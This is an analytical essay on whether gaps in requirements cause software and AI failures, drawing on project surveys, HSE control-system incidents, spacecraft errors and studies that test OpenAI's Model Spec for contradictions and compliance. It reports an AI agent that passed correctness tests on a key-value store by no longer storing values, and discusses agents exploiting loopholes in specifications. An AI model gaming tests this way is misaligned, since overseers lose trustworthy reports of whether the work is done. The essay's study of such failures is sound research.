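The most explicit version is in *Superintelligence Safety* by Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), two researchers in Vienna. They discussed King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and an imaginary AI system that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. They regarded both wishes as requirements that hadn't been stated precisely enough. Formal logic would remove some of the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to define which objects count as paperclips. They saw no general solution to incomplete requirements in their field at the time. They added that even a perfect specification wouldn't restrain a malevolent system that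 ignored it.

Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, added that such a system could create hazards even if none of its functions failed. They were preparing a web questionnaire to ask people of different ages and professions what they would want from such a system. Neither paper cites a survey of project failure. Kaindl and Ferdigg based their conclusion on what they called the "common wisdom" of requirements engineering.

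Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make a similar argument about software that AI agents write. They use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what the written requirements state, and argue that in a changing world nobody can generally certify that this gap is closed. They cite older theory in support, including Fred Brooks on the difficulty of deciding what to build and economists' work on why no contract can cover every contingency.

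*When is misalignment just a bug*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on its author's engineering experience. It describes a stationary delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had written a rule against this because it hadn't occurred to anyone that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

Arguments from the surveys themselves are harder to find. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* cites the CHAOS reports, but it is about checking program code, which a reviewer can't do properly without knowing what the code is for. It credits the reports with confirming that the most expensive defects come from misunderstood or missing requirements, although the 1994 survey didn't measure the cost of defects.

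So the flaws in the CHAOS reports do little to weaken the argument about AI. Krentsel and colleagues base that argument on how people form and express their wishes, so evidence that Standish's sample was biased does not refute it.

### What people leave unwritten

The claim that requirements are often incomplete is the safest of the four. Percentages published by Verner and colleagues in 2005 imply that about 60% of all the projects they surveyed began with incomplete or wrong requirements.

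Careful engineers also discover requirements late. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) wrote in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that people continue to discover requirements for spacecraft and many other complicated systems into deployment and beyond.

Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons for this. People can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the general rule behind their judgment. People also find out what they want by using the product. A company may not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Finally, nobody can consider every situation in advance.

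One of their examples concerns a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI agent was asked to make one faster. Its version achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test used predictable values, so the program could generate each one again instead of storing it. The requirements left out that a store must keep what people put in it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of this either. The test was also at fault, because real users store arbitrary values. In Burkin's notation, this second mistake was a false assumption in Asm, not a missing requirement.

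Krentsel and colleagues show that nobody can rule out gaps in a specification, but they don't measure those gaps. Their argument applies equally whether a specification lacks one trivial rule or a vital one.

### Accidents and near misses

The surveys are less useful for judging whether incomplete requirements make the software itself fail, because they mostly count a project as a failure if it was late, over budget or cancelled. A meeting scheduler that arrives a year late fails by this standard even if it harms nobody, while one that arrives on time but shows everyone's private appointments to the whole company could count as a success. Studies of accidents and dangerous errors are closer to what people fear from AI.

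The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. Control systems are the instruments and software that run industrial equipment. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis of incidents from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as percentages, from which the numbers of incidents follow:

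| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system went into use | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

This is better evidence than the CHAOS list because HSE assigned a cause to each incident instead of asking for general opinions, and because its list of causes covers the whole life of a system. HSE could therefore have attributed the incidents to other causes, but specification was still the most common by a wide margin.

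HSE had no comparison group of safe systems. The booklet was meant to raise awareness, and it used cases showing that people could have prevented obvious defects. Such cases may well favour specification mistakes over random breakdowns. "Inadequate" covers requirements that were wrong as well as those that were missing. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share attributable to specification could be between about 29% and 61%.

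O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from a book on industrial accidents, quotes HSE's conclusion and describes a case that shows how such a fault arises. A plant relied on its ordinary water supply for fighting fires. An alarm was supposed to sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could make another supply available. Somebody shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect that there was no water.

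In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz studied requirements errors in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post with the same title as her paper, integration and system testing had uncovered 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. These totals cover safety-related software errors in general, not just missing requirements.

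The evidence from the two spacecraft can support either side of the argument about AI. Even on projects with so much at stake, 209 dangerous errors remained until the late stages of testing. But the engineers caught them before the systems went into use, and the blog post suggests that the development process was therefore effective. Testing can catch a missing requirement only if testers recognise bad behaviour even when the specification doesn't mention it.

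### Searching the Model Spec for faults

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likens the Model Spec to a constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases". The company revises it in response to public complaints, ambiguities found in testing, and new products. So the dispute is mainly about how many gaps behaviour specifications have and how serious they are, rather than whether they have any.

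In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the Model Spec of August 2026 for pairs of rules that no response could satisfy together. Each section of the Model Spec has a level of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so the researchers looked only for conflicts between rules at the same level. They extracted 405 rules, sorted them into 32 groups by level and subject, and had a language model examine each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, show that no response could obey both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five.

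In one of these, a user wants explanatory comments added to a program that contains a syntax error, and asks for only the code in return. The assistant shouldn't change parts of a text without being asked, but code that people intend to run should work, so it breaks a rule whether or not it corrects the error. In another, a developer needs a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program that will read the output automatically. The assistant is supposed to translate without comment under one rule and point out false premises under another.

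At least one of the five is doubtful. A user describes how she put her child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." The researchers see a conflict between a rule that permits polite reassurance and a rule against flattery. But the first rule doesn't require reassurance, so a kind and honest answer would satisfy both.

Four or five conflicts among 405 rules is not many, but there may be more, because the method compares rules only within a group. It can't find situations that no rule covers. Still, a contradiction of this kind is also an omission, because one sentence about which rule takes precedence would remove it. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and began internal discussions.

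The experiment also showed that an AI model can easily report faults that don't exist. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the whole document and asked for contradictions, it reported 9 in one set-up and 16 in another, all of them false. When they gave it the grouped rules but didn't demand proof, it reported 221 contradictions, of which 3 were real. Usually an exception or an example elsewhere in the text resolved the supposed conflict.

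Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in specifications indirectly. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. They gave these to 12 models from four companies and noted where the answers differed most. They reasoned that unclear rules make training signals inconsistent, so models will make different choices. They then had three of the 12 models, including one of the five from OpenAI, judge whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec.

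The judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of cases where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of cases where the models disagreed little. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no way to obey every rule. For example, when a request for risky information may have a legitimate research purpose, refusing it breaks the rule about assuming good intentions, but answering it fully breaks the safety rules.

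The same figures show that at least one answer was acceptable in about 90% of the most divisive cases. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so fault rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The result also depends heavily on the judges, who agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Counting a fault whenever any judge objected, instead of only when a majority did, raises the 9.7% to 49.4%. That disagreement is itself some evidence that the rules are unclear. Several of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but they chose OpenAI's document because it was then the only detailed public one.

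Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is poor evidence about a document, since it may come from differences in training or ability. A model's developer may also have trained it on an older version of the rules. The method can also miss a contradiction if every model resolves it in the same way.

### Tests that start from the document

Tests drawn only from a specification can't reveal a need that it leaves out. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against behaviour specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 test inputs for each statement. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts, each written for one of 225 clauses in the Model Spec. A model could pass all these tests and still behave badly in a situation that no clause covers. OpenAI runs separate safety tests that focus directly on harm, so the Model Spec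 isn't its only standard.

Some written rules may have no test either. OpenAI seems to group its test prompts by short codes in the text of the Model Spec, and Xie and colleagues found that 126 of their 405 rules (31%) had no code, though prompts for other rules may still test some of these. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI's safety documentation for its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex doesn't clearly include a test of whether the model stays within an agreed scope of autonomy or pauses for approval when it should.

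A more complete specification wouldn't help with a system that breaks the rules it already has. Guo and Wolfe found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of their tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. So GPT-5.4 Thinking broke or fell short of a written rule in about one test in eight.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make such requests. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also got the highest score, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe gave it a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt. The Model Spec should in theory have been enough, but the notes made the grading more accurate, which suggests that even a capable model sometimes needs help to apply the text as OpenAI intended.

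No requirements survey measures whether a trained model follows its specification. OpenAI says a model may depart from the text because training lags behind a new version, accidentally teaches the wrong thing, or produces the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations.

### When a gap does harm

Whether gaps in a specification lead to harm depends on what the system does in cases its instructions don't cover. Ordinary scheduling software does only what its programmers built, so if nobody thought of reminders, it sends none. An AI assistant with the same instructions might send one anyway, because it has learned from a great deal of text how people arrange meetings. OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training without the advice. The Model Spec also gives general guidance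 for unforeseen cases, such as preferring reversible actions.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows a gap in the Model Spec that did little damage. A user in a dangerous situation asked how to build a gun from household items. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated every answer as compliant, so the Model Spec didn't distinguish the helpful refusals from the others.

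OpenAI doubts that intelligence alone can fill every gap, because people disagree about what it means to be helpful and safe, and a smarter model can't look up the right answer. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that an experienced developer may question contradictory requirements, whereas an AI system that writes software may build something plausible that preserves the mistake. Developers' questions could partly explain why incomplete requirements so often did no lasting harm in the project surveys. Most of the projects in Verner's survey that completed their requirements late still succeeded, so somebody on those projects must have noticed what was missing.

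An AI agent may also exploit a gap in its requirements. The agent that sped up the key-value store kept changing the program until it got a better score, and an omission in the requirements made a very good score possible. The surveys have no equivalent of this problem, because an ordinary program doesn't look for loopholes in its specification. Kaindl and Ferdigg's paperclip story is an extreme version of the problem.

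People who commission software are also protected because they can reject a bad program or ask for changes before they rely on it. Users of an AI assistant can complain too, and OpenAI revises the Model Spec partly in response, but by then the assistant may have sent the email or paid the refund. People outside the arrangement, like the wheelchair user at the crossing, never agreed to accept the system.

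The number of situations also matters. Suppose people send an AI system a billion requests a day, its specification settles 99.9% of them, and the system handles 99% of the rest sensibly. A million requests a day then fall into gaps in the specification, and the system mishandles 10,000 of them. That many mistakes could do a lot of harm, even though both percentages are high. But most of the mistakes might be trivial, and a specification with twice as many gaps could be safer if the system handled the serious cases well.

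Researchers could measure the link between gaps in specifications and harm by studying AI incidents the way HSE studied control system incidents. They would collect cases in which an AI system hurt someone or caused damage, and record whether its specification didn't cover the situation, contradicted itself, or was clear but wasn't followed. They would also need a comparison group of similar situations that ended without harm.
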